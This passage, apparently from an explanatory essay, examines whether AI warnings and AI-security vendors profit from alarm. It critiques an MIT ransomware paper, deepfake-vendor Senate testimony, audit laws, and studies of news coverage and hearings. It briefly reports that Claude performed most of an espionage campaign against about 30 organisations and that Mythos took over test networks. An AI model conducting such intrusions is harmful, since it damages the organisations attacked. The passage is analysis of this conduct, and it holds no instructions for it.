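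A measure that gains two or three days is weak protection against catastrophe. That doesn't show the announcement was a stunt, because a delay can hurt the company even if it does little for the world. Anthropic gave up weeks on its most important product while its competitors kept working. The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it was likely to find six weeks at one company inadequate, but it still called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Retired officials make the same argument against regulation, and here it limits how far a company will act on its own warning.

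### Alarm from people with nothing to sell

People who don't sell AI also warn of its dangers, which weakens the theory that the warnings are a sales strategy. Hinton said in May 2023 that he was leaving Google because he wanted to criticise it freely and feared what its AI systems might do. The academics who signed the extinction statement aren't paid for selling chatbots. AISI, METR and the AI Futures Project may gain influence when people take AI seriously, but they don't receive Anthropic's revenue.

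The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. It is harder to tell whether this request was a sales strategy. Many of the employees presumably own shares in their employers, so they profit when the technology looks powerful, but they would also lose money if governments used the tools.

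Independent experts also disagree about the danger. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has no AI products to sell, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely that at least one camp of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. The independent signatories therefore show that the executives did not invent the worry, but it could still be mistaken.

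The best supported of the four charges is that warnings of danger advertise the power of the developers' models. Mythos brought Anthropic weeks of attention that no advertising budget could have bought, and the company presumably noticed. Yew and Judge cite the companies' own statements to show that safety work can serve as a reason to delay binding law, at least for the period up to 2024. The evidence that warnings draw attention away from present harms is weak, and Sacks's charge conflicts with the text of the law he was complaining about.

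Even the best-supported charge concerns Anthropic's motive for warning of danger, but the banks needed to know whether the warning was accurate. AISI found that Mythos could take over a poorly defended network in three out of ten attempts, which gave banks equally good reasons to buy access to the model and to fix their software.

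## What do sellers of AI security, testing and audits gain from alarm?

A bank that decided to fix its software after hearing about Mythos probably needed outside help, which many companies sell. Security companies charge a yearly subscription for software that monitors a customer's network or ranks its weak points. Deepfake detection companies charge to check recordings and images. Testers charge to attack an AI model and report what went wrong, auditors charge to check whether a developer follows its own safety rules, and insurers collect premiums.

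When these safety vendors' products work, nothing happens. A customer that had a quiet year can't easily tell whether the product stopped an attack or nobody tried one, so it has to decide what to pay by estimating the danger. Suppose a company thinks it has a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $10 million, and a product would halve that chance. The product is worth up to $100,000 a year. If the company comes to believe that AI has raised the chance to 6%, the same product is worth up to $300,000 a year, even though the vendor hasn't improved it.

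A frightening estimate is more useful to a vendor if it comes from a university or a government agency. Often the customer's own head of security most needs that trusted source, because they have to ask a finance director for the money. The director is more likely to be persuaded by a finding from MIT than by one from the supplier. A government agency's warning may be even more persuasive, because a director who ignored it would have to justify that decision after an attack.

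### A ransomware figure from MIT

Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83% of some 2,800 ransomware attacks to criminals who use AI. Its blunter subtitle was "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven".

Michael Siegel directs Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at MIT's business school, and Sander Zeijlemaker is affiliated with it. The other two authors, Vidit Baxi and Sharavanan Raajah, worked for Safe Security, which Baxi co-founded. Safe Security sells software that estimates how likely a company is to suffer a cyberattack and how much an attack would cost. According to its *About Us* page, its customers include T-Mobile, Verizon and Delta, and it raised $70 million in 2025.

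Siegel and colleagues labelled eight criminal groups as users of AI and counted every attack by those groups as an AI attack, without looking for signs of AI in each one. The table gives the groups' attacks in 2024 and the kind of source that the paper's notes cite beside each name. It also includes two groups that didn't get the label.

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Source cited beside the group's name |
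|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Government advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's blog post |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page about one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's report on its alleged use of AI |
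| Play | 340 | Not labelled as using AI |
| Medusa | 199 | Not labelled as using AI |

The notes also cite a Microsoft blog post and a GitHub list as sources for a longer list of 29 groups, but don't show which entries these sources support.

The advisory cited for LockBit doesn't say that the group used AI, even though the government advisories look like the strongest evidence. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote it with the FBI and agencies in six other countries. *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023) mentions AI once in 29 pages, in general advice that tools such as ChatGPT make fake emails harder to recognise. It lists 39 programs that LockBit's attackers had misused, most of them ordinary tools for jobs such as compressing files or controlling a computer remotely. CISA published it in June 2023, so it can't be evidence of how anyone carried out an attack in 2024.

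A single label for LockBit also makes little sense, because LockBit rents its software to many unconnected criminals, and CISA warns in the advisory that their methods vary greatly. If one of them had used a chatbot to write a convincing email, that would not show that the others had done the same. Without the LockBit label, the paper's share falls from 81% to 52%.

FunkSec fits the label best. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* reports an assessment that the group had probably used generative AI to help develop its ransomware. Its 74 attacks are 2.6% of the total, but that figure would also be a poor estimate of the true share, since other groups may well have used chatbots without anyone noticing.

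The total of 2,811 attacks is also odd. It is exactly the number made in 2024 by the ten groups in the table, though a reader would assume it covered all the ransomware attacks the researchers could find. The 80.83% is therefore the eight labelled groups' share of the attacks by those ten, and it leaves out every other ransomware group. The paper's table is headed "Top 10 AI Associated Ransomware Threat Actors", which would make the share 100%. Elsewhere Siegel and colleagues wrote that the top ten account for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. If so, the eight made about 65% of all attacks, and the subtitle was wrong even if every label was right.

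A high share wouldn't have shown that companies were in more danger, either. The subscription in the earlier example became more valuable because the customer thought an attack was more likely, but the share of attacks that involve AI could rise from zero to 80% while the number of attacks stayed the same. In the paper's figures, the ten groups' attacks rose by only 2%, from 2,751 in 2023 to 2,811 in 2024, and LockBit's fell by 29%, although Siegel and colleagues wrote of a "dramatic surge".

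The examples of AI at work are no better. Siegel and colleagues called WannaCry and NotPetya, two pieces of malware from 2017, examples of AI-powered attacks that spread by themselves. Programs have spread by themselves since the 1980s, and they don't need AI to do it. Siegel and colleagues also wrote in their university paper that AI-generated phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, had increased by more than 1,000% since 2022. Their source was a press release from SlashNext, which sells protection against phishing. According to its headline, all phishing emails, not only those generated by AI, had risen by 1,265% since the launch of ChatGPT.

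Yandle advised looking for the bootlegger in the details of rules, and the same advice works for research papers. Siegel and colleagues recommended many defences that Safe doesn't sell. They also recommended "automated AI driven risk quantification", which is Safe's main business, and cited a post on Safe's blog as the source.

### Ties, headlines and a withdrawal

The paper showed that two authors worked for Safe, but its title page gave only Siegel's posts at MIT, not his tie to the company. Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* lists him as an adviser, along with a professor of cryptography. Techzine reported that two MIT professors sat on the company's board and that Safe was funding the collaboration. The word "board" is a little misleading, because technical advisers usually just advise a company, while a board of directors runs it. Safe's list doesn't show whether the advisers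 were paid. Even an unpaid adviser has a reason to want the company to do well, so the paper should have disclosed the tie.

Safe Security had been using MIT's name for years. Its company history mentions joint research with MIT in 2018, and its publicity described its data models as "co-developed with MIT". Universities encourage this kind of cooperation, and it can produce good work. It also meant Safe had much to gain from a striking result under MIT's name, whatever its staff thought of the evidence.

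The claim became stronger as it spread. The body of the paper attributed the attacks to groups that used AI, but the executive summary said AI "drives" them. Safe Security's blog post *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* later said AI was "responsible for automating over 80% of ransomware operations". The post then described Safe's new Threat Center, a service for tracking criminal groups, and ended with an invitation to book a demonstration.

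MIT Sloan did the most to publicize the figure, with a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. The trade press repeated the figure in September 2025. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, said the statistic "isn't theoretical" and came from comprehensive real-world data. The headline of TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* inverted the figure, treating attacks by groups without the label as attacks without AI.

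Accounts of the work also began to leave out Safe's name. Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, credited both partners in the text but only the university in the headline. Expedient's *The AI Paradox* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells cloud services, called the work "a recent MIT Sloan analysis". A second vendor was using MIT's authority to support a claim that had come partly from the first, and customers reading the post could not tell that a security company was involved.

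That autumn the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "almost complete nonsense", as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports. Beaumont complained that it described nearly every major ransomware group as using AI but gave no evidence, and said that many of the groups he monitored did not use it. He also objected that it treated Emotet, malware that had been gone for years, as driven by AI, though the paper's wording, "AI-like features", was slightly more careful. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, said he had laughed at the title and then laughed harder at the methodology.

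Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* includes Beaumont's argument about how criminals break into systems. He wrote that the companies that clean up after attacks keep finding the same familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and equipment that nobody has updated. Readers can check what he says about the MIT Sloan paper by following its notes, but they have to take his word for what he saw while monitoring the criminal groups.

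MIT Sloan took the paper down and said it was being updated after recent reviews. Siegel told reporters that its main points were that the use of AI in ransomware attacks is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. Those points are reasonable, but the second is hard to reconcile with the paper's own measurement, which it gave to two decimal places.

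The university also rewrote its blog post. The new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, has an editor's note about the change and no longer gives the figure that had made its advice seem urgent. The advice itself, which may be sound, is the same and includes automated risk analysis that uses AI to spot threats and predict their effects. Pixel Envy noticed that TechRadar reported the withdrawal under the same writer's name as its first article but didn't mention that article. A finance director who approved a purchase in September because of the 80% figure might not have heard that MIT had withdrawn it.

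Nothing suggests that anyone at MIT or Safe made up the figure. The mistakes look like those of people who expected to find a lot of AI and didn't check carefully when they did. But a commercial partner that sells protection from a danger is badly placed to notice when someone overstates it, and MIT's name made readers less likely to check.

### Deepfake companies before the Senate

Lawmakers sometimes invite sellers to testify. On 16 April 2024, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the danger that deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, posed to that year's elections. The witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) includes the heads of DeepMedia, Reality Defender and Resemble AI. All three companies sell deepfake detection, and Resemble AI also sells artificial voices. The only other witness, according to NTD's *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing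 on ‘Oversight of AI* (2024), was David Scanlan, secretary of state of New Hampshire, where voters had received calls that January from a fake Joe Biden telling them not to vote in the primary.

These witnesses disclosed their interest, unlike the national security officials whose letters left out who was paying them. In the opening paragraphs of *Written Testimony of Rijul Gupta*, Gupta (2024) introduced DeepMedia as "a leading Deepfake Detection and AI Security company". For a vendor, this sort of disclosure is also free advertising, because the company can tell every later customer that it has advised the Senate.

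Ben Colman of Reality Defender told senators that "we must treat deepfakes with equal or greater importance" than the worst content that came before them. Courthouse News quoted the line in a report that called the witnesses "a panel of experts", though it also said that Colman's firm detects AI content. Reality Defender sells a way to find deepfakes, which any platform that has to remove them would need. Many people with no product to sell would still agree with Colman.

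The senators had good reason to invite these witnesses, since people who build detectors see a great many fakes. But none of the four was an independent researcher who compares detectors, or worked for a social media platform that would have to use them. This matters because a detector can have an impressive accuracy figure and still be of little use. Suppose a platform checks a million clips, of which 1,000 are fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags only 2% of the genuine clips. It will flag 950 fakes and 19,980 genuine clips, so more than 95% of the flagged clips will be genuine. If the platform deleted them all just before an election, it would mostly be removing genuine clips. A company that sells detectors could explain this to a committee, but it has little reason to.

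### Laws that require an audit

A company that sells audits has to persuade customers one at a time, unless a law requires them to buy. California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models for weaknesses and sells protection for them, launched that July, while the legislature was still debating the bill. One of its co-founders, Dan Hendrycks, also directed the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm was one of the bill's official sponsors.

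Opponents of the bill said that Hendrycks was promoting a law that would bring customers to his own company, Gray Swan. He responded by giving up his shares in the company, and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their shares in AI companies. Andreessen's fund, which campaigned against the bill, kept its investments.

Critics were right to object while Hendrycks held shares in Gray Swan, because a person who helps write a rule shouldn't own part of a company that could profit from it. He should have resolved this before the launch. But the shares are a weak explanation for his views, since his center had organised the statement on extinction a year before Gray Swan appeared. Opponents of the bill still had to answer his arguments after he gave up the shares.

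In 2025, drafts of California's next attempt, SB 53, also had an audit clause, which would have made large developers hire independent auditors from 2030. Legislators removed it before they passed the bill. The bill's sponsors were advocacy groups such as Encode, which are Baptists in Yandle's terms. Audit firms, the potential bootleggers, were not sponsors. If they also wanted the clause, they were not powerful enough to save it.

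Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. The federal government has moved faster by asking companies to promise audits. Under an accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, on 31 January 2027, which gives the first auditors an unusual chance to shape the standards they will work to.

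So far this is a small market, since few companies build frontier models. But where the law requires audits, those companies must buy them every year. When other states write their own laws, auditors who already work for the six companies will have experience that newcomers lack. They will also be the obvious people for a legislature to ask whether audits should cover more companies.

Before a law passes, auditors gain if legislators think AI is dangerous. Afterwards, if the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor gains by keeping the developer happy and could lose next year's contract over a frightening report. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Auditors hired this way may therefore be more likely to understate the dangers of AI than to exaggerate them. A law can reduce the pressure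 to please the developer by having a public body assign the auditors, by making developers change them every few years, or by banning auditors from selling the developer anything else. Firms that sell both testing and protection would lose a good deal of business under such a ban, so a vendor's attitude to it would be a fair test of what the vendor wants from the law.

### What the sellers know

Some of what vendors publish is worth using, because they often have the best data. A company that cleans up after ransomware attacks can examine the victims' computers, which professors and civil servants rarely can. Even CISA relied partly on security companies for its account of LockBit, and cited them. The MIT paper's exaggeration suited the security industry, but the people who exposed it came from that industry, and Beaumont based his case on what incident response companies find.

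Security companies usually let others check their claims by publishing the technical traces that attackers leave behind, such as internet addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files, so that other defenders can search for them. Anthropic's 2025 account of a spying campaign said Claude had done most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations. Infosecurity Magazine reports that experts criticised the company for leaving out such traces. The ransomware paper had the same defect, because readers couldn't look up what AI had done in any particular one of the 2,272 attacks.

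People with no product to sell also recommend testing. CISA and its partners, which stated that they endorsed no commercial product, urged organisations to test their defences continually against LockBit's methods. Most of their other recommendations were routine and fairly cheap: longer passwords, prompt updates, and offline copies of important files. CISA also offers some checks free of charge. Siegel and colleagues, writing about the same criminals, wanted basic precautions too, but with AI to automate them. A company that read only their MIT paper could easily have concluded that it needed to buy a good deal of new software.

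Outside review of AI developers has support beyond the firms that would be paid for it. The nonprofit METR's review, not Anthropic's public risk report, revealed how unsure the company was in August about its own speed-up.

The danger that the MIT paper overstated has also grown since. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which does not sell security products, forecast that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective, and expected the biggest change to come from finding and exploiting software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine quoted the forecast but doubted that AI would replace human attackers soon. In 2026 the AI Security Institute watched Mythos take over a simulated company network without human help. A careful count of ransomware attacks in 2026 might show that a large share used AI. Whoever makes that count will have to examine each attack, and will probably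 need the vendors' records.

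## What do studies of news coverage and hearings show?

The MIT paper reached its 80% by labeling each criminal group and then counting. Researchers who study how people talk about AI label and count newspaper articles and speeches in much the same way, so their numbers also depend on who assigns the labels. They have good evidence that journalists covering AI quote the industry more than anyone else, and that arguments against regulation often appear in news about AI policy. They have much less evidence that any of this changes what lawmakers do, and they have written very little about firms that profit from alarm.

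### How to code a news story

This kind of research is called discourse analysis, the systematic study of texts and speech to find who speaks, what they take for granted and which accounts dominate. Some researchers simply read closely and argue for an interpretation. Those who want numbers usually work like this:

1. They choose texts by a rule that other people could follow, such as every article about AI in one newspaper over three months.
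2. They write a codebook, which lists the labels (called codes) and explains when each one applies.
3. Two people read every text and label it without consulting each other.
4. They measure how often the two agree.
5. They settle the disagreements, usually by talking them over, and count the labels.

The comparison of ExxonMobil's research with its advertisements was a study of this general kind. Here is an invented news story to practise on:

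> A bill before the state senate would make AI developers report serious accidents within three days. "Rules like this will send our best engineers to Shanghai," said Dana Cole, a former deputy energy secretary who advises the chip maker Norvell. Norvell's chief executive met the governor on Tuesday. The governor's spokesman said later that the state "can't afford to fall behind". Two parents' groups support the bill.

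Suppose the codebook has four codes. "National interest" means an argument that a rule would help a rival country. "Revolving door" means that a former official works for a company in an area the official used to regulate. "Private meeting" means a meeting with officials that lobbying laws don't cover. "Government adopts industry framing" means that an official repeats a company's argument. Two careful coders might produce this:

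| Passage | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Cole's remark about Shanghai | National interest | National interest |
| Cole's career | Revolving door | No code, because Cole regulated energy and not chips |
| The meeting with the governor | Private meeting | No code, because Norvell may have registered the meeting |
| "Can't afford to fall behind" | Government adopts industry framing | National interest |

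The two coders agree on one passage in four, although neither has made an obvious mistake. The results omit the parents' groups because the codebook has no code for them. The coders also can't record whether engineers really would leave for Shanghai, so the finished count will measure how common that argument is but not whether it's true.

A high rate of agreement can also mislead if the code is rare. Suppose two coders check 100 articles for the national interest argument. Both find it in 10 articles, neither finds it in 80, and they disagree about the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90% of the articles, which sounds excellent. But each coder found the argument in only 15 articles, and two people who each handed out 15 labels at random would agree about 74.5% of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this luck:

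kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers want at least 0.7 or 0.8 before they trust a count.

### A hundred articles on AI rules

Birhane and colleagues used a much longer codebook. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation, and the team listed 27 mechanisms that can help companies capture that regulation. The mechanisms fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, such as lobbying; conflicting roles, such as officials who own shares in a company they oversee; pressure on other businesses; evasion of the law; and influence over research and public debate.

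The team then coded 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from the experts' existing collection. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, 79 in the articles from the experts' collection and 170 in the Reuters ones. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

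They also found that 49 of the 100 articles contained at least one narrative that served to justify capture. The table lists some of the most common narratives and the share of articles that contained each.

| Narrative | All 100 articles | 25 from the experts' collection | 75 from Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | 16% | 24% | 13% |
| Rules are red tape | 15% | 28% | 11% |
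| Competitiveness matters more | 12% | 24% | 8% |
| Rules are unclear or inconsistent | 7% | 12% | 5% |

Birhane and colleagues rank national interest third, which puts it between 12% and 15%. This category covers warnings about falling behind other countries and about "the AI race", the argument that the retired security officials favour most.

These narratives were about two or three times as common in the experts' articles as in the Reuters ones. The gap was wider for lobbying, which the coders found in 40% of the experts' articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. The experts meet every week to discuss corporate influence, so they naturally collect articles about it. The team knew this, and used those 25 articles mainly to test the codebook. The Reuters articles are therefore the better guide to ordinary coverage, and even the most common narrative appears in only about one in eight of them.

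The Reuters sample is itself skewed toward articles about companies. To narrow down thousands of search results, the team kept only articles whose headline contained at least one of 17 words. Ten were "CEO", "Musk" or the name of a technology company, and none referred to a university, a union or a charity. The filter would have excluded an article headlined "Nurses demand limits on hospital AI" but kept "Google unveils AI tool for hospitals", at least until someone checked whether it was about regulation.

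Before they discussed their work, the two coders chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles. They had at least one mechanism in common for another 44, and none for the remaining 35. Exact matches are hard to reach with 27 codes and several allowed per article. The 35 articles with no overlap are more concerning, because both coders belonged to the research team and used the same definitions.

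The two coders settled their differences by reviewing the evidence together, and dropped codes they couldn't agree on. In one case, the French AI company Mistral had partnered with a German defence start-up, reportedly to get closer to the German government. One coder called this economic coercion of a government and the other didn't. The team decided that coercion requires an explicit threat, and removed the code. That seems right, but such a discussion shows only that two colleagues can agree. Another team using the same codebook might get quite different numbers.

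Some of the codes also require a judgment that a news story can't support. To apply "misinterpret laws", a coder has to decide that a company's reading of copyright or privacy law is wrong, but courts haven't settled many of these questions. To apply "conflation of public and private interest", the coder has to decide that someone mixed the two "irrationally". An industry lawyer would use these codes much less often than Birhane would.

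Capture requires a policy that harms the public interest, as well as a mechanism such as lobbying. Birhane and colleagues' coders could record lobbying without knowing whether the lobbyist had argued for a bad rule or against one, so the study's 89 articles don't necessarily describe captured regulators. Birhane and colleagues write that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results can't show that any mechanism caused a regulatory outcome. They also say that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but that conclusion has to rest on the other research they review, because their count of mechanisms can't support it.

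In eight of the study's 12 articles with the competitiveness narrative, the coders also found a government adopting the industry's framing. This matters because a claim that AI rules hurt competitiveness sounds less self-serving from a minister than from a chief executive. But a news article rarely shows who persuaded whom, or whether they already agreed.

### Six Senate hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including the one with the deepfake companies. The witnesses included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and the magazine publisher Condé Nast, the president of Microsoft, several professors and a former OpenAI engineer.

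Leach's count of the witnesses is inconsistent. The methods section gives 21 and an appendix names 21, but in the results Leach writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". The appendix places eight of the 21 only in the technology industry and gives five others a past or present tie to it. The industry's share was therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on whether those five are included. That is a large share, but not enough to say that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the industry. A tie to the industry is also a poor guide to what a witness will say about it, since one of the five is Gary Marcus, who thinks AI developers' warnings are a sales routine.

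Leach identifies three assumptions that industry witnesses and senators shared in 15 hours of testimony: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American AI companies advance American values. Leach calls the last "AI nationalism", and it works much like the argument about a race with China. If AI expresses American freedom, strict rules look foreign. Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia, for example, warned senators against China's "state-driven approach" and contrasted it with America's reliance on markets.

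Leach argues that senators often repeated the industry's claims but left out the qualifications. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company hoped to build tools that would one day help with climate change and cancer, but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without saying, as Altman had, that these uses lay in the future.

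This is a good example, though Blumenthal also mentioned screening X-rays, which AI could already do. Leach's other main example is weaker because Senator Dick Durbin kept the qualification. He spoke of "the positive potential of AI" and said drug companies "could" use it to find new treatments. Two senators are weak evidence of a habit, and Leach doesn't count how often senators kept or dropped the qualifications.

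The order of the hearings is a bigger problem for Leach's argument. Leach tries to show that senators absorbed the idea that AI is unstoppable by quoting William Dally of Nvidia, who said "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally testified at the third. Leach also writes that senators took up AI nationalism after industry witnesses laid it out. But Senator Chris Coons raised his worry about Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, before either Dally or Gupta had testified.

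The industry may still have influenced both senators. Altman and an IBM executive spoke at the first hearing, and technology companies had been telling Congress about China for years. But Booker can't have taken his genie metaphor from Dally's testimony. It is just as possible that witnesses had learned what senators like to hear.

Leach coded the transcripts alone, so agreement between coders can't be measured, and some passages could easily have received a different code. Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush with "no rules" and few law enforcers. Leach takes this as a sign that Blumenthal thought AI was unstoppable, because the senator had just said that a pause wouldn't happen. Another coder might have marked it as a call for regulation, which Blumenthal did want. In September 2023, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of powerful models to get a licence.

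Leach also writes, following the linguist Emily Bender, that AI "will never live up to" the hype. Reading transcripts can't test this forecast, and AI's progress since the hearings has made it look less likely. If some of the promised benefits are real, a senator who believes in them may simply be well informed.

### Whom journalists quote

Counting sources is much easier than identifying narratives, because two coders will seldom disagree about where a person works. The results are more consistent too. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, looked at eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. It found that nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products and announcements. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many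 as relied on government, according to the institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Elon Musk alone appeared in 12% of the articles.

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 worked for commercial technology companies. People from civil society organisations made up 3.5% of those mentioned. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called people from the industry "AI experts" but described a professor at Berkeley as an "outside expert". Jonathan Tanner and John Bryden's 2023 analysis of 1,000 articles, which Birhane and colleagues cite, found nobody from civil society among the 25 most quoted people and organisations.

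Nobody knows what share of the sources in news coverage should come from companies. A reporter writing about a new Microsoft product has to speak to Microsoft, and quoting an executive doesn't imply agreement. Readers can also see that the executive works for the company and allow for it, so the company isn't borrowing anyone else's authority. They are more likely to be misled when someone with a company salary appears as a professor.

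A related Reuters Institute study, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The 49 academics with industry ties, 16% of the total, received 64.8% of the news mentions but 18.3% of the academic citations. In each country ten people received at least 70% of the mentions, while more than half of the academics received none. The study found no significant relation between how often other scholars cited an academic and how often journalists mentioned them.

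Companies have large press offices, and reporters in a hurry go back to people who give quick, usable quotes. Some journalists admitted taking quotes from press releases and from other outlets' articles, so an academic who appears once will probably appear again, at almost no expense to the company.

But the companies may also have hired professors because they were already famous. The institute acknowledges this possibility, and its data can't show whether fame led to the job or the job led to fame. The news mentions also run from 1980 to September 2019, before most people had heard of OpenAI, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to coverage today.

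Later studies give fairly good counts of who speaks in a few serious newspapers, but much less is known about what those people say about danger, or about the news that everyone else reads. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) points out that six of the most comprehensive studies took most of their data from the *New York Times*, although most people get their news from free websites. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that research on AI news rarely looks at AI's risks.

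### What people in Washington told interviewers

News articles and transcripts also miss what happens in private. Wei and colleagues tried to fill this gap with their 2024 interviews. After agenda-setting, the forms of influence that came up most were advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings (13 of the 17 interviews), influence through academics (10), and the selective release of information (9). Influence through the media and influence through social or intellectual status each came up in 7.

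Status is the closest of these to borrowed authority, because it means policymakers adopt a view partly out of respect for the person who holds it. Some interviewees thought elected officials just liked to be seen with "the cool tech CEO". A former congressional staffer described a subtler case from another industry. A cryptocurrency exchange had hired former senior officials with experience in preventing cybercrime, and sent people to a congressional hearing. The staffer said they offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. A senator with no background in the subject would struggle to tell the two apart, and couldn't safely ignore either.

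The interview counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Wei and colleagues showed each interviewee a table of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy, and people recognise things on a list that they might never have raised themselves. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts separately and reported "very high" agreement, but they published no figure. The interviews are most useful for the stories and disagreements they contain. For example, many interviewees thought that companies had too much influence over the media, but they also observed that plenty of outlets are "super anti-tech".

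### The side that few researchers study

Every narrative that Birhane and colleagues found argues against binding rules or for more AI, partly because they looked for narratives that excuse capture, which they understand mainly as weak regulation. Their codebook has a code for playing down AI's risks but none for exaggerating them. If a security company invented an AI crime wave to sell software, its claims would at most count as "hyping technologies". Leach's three assumptions also favour the developers, so someone who read only these two studies might conclude that companies never gain from public fear of AI.

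Much less research covers messages that express alarm about AI. Swoboda and colleagues argue that talk of extinction strengthens the case for regulating AI now, but they rely on selected examples rather than a coded sample. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps. A text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, represents those who fear extinction. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents those who want to speed up AI development. A text from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harm to marginalised communities, represents the critics of AI as it is now.

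Oldenburg and Papyshev examined what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what role technology plays, and how much people can still change. They conclude that the three camps, which agree on almost nothing else, all treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the camp's own remedy. But that would apply to nearly any warning. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking or expect heart disease does not think the patient's future is fixed. The Distributed AI Research Institute explicitly rejects the idea that technology follows a set course, yet Oldenburg and Papyshev still find a kind of determinism in its text.

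The choice of texts also limits what the comparison can show about alarm raised for commercial reasons. One text is by Andreessen, an investor, and the other two are by research organisations, so none comes from a company that both builds AI and warns about it. The institute that fears extinction wants an international halt to the most advanced development, a demand that an AI developer could not easily use to promote its products.

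Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. In 2024, "safe" and related words appeared 687 times, "risk" 386 times, and "ethics" and its variants seven times. Over the whole period, only 16 of the articles used any form of "ethics". The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word.

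These figures fit the criticism that AI developers would rather talk about safety than about fairness or power, but a company can discuss discrimination without using the word "ethics". The count also doesn't distinguish between uses of "safe" that reassure customers and uses that frighten them, so someone would have to read the sentences to find out whether the 687 mentions came from a worried company or a complacent one.

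For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used a topic model to sort millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They identify whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of the main arguments about AI. This is useful for seeing what people argue about, but a topic model doesn't record their commercial interests, such as whether someone calling for a slowdown sells security software.

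Sellers of security, testing and audits hardly appear in any of this research. Leach puts the three chief executives from the deepfake hearing, who sell protection from AI, in the same "Tech Industry" category as Altman. Wei and colleagues briefly discuss auditors, but their worry is that auditors may not be independent enough of the companies they check, partly because both go to the same events. They don't ask whether auditors gain when lawmakers are frightened.

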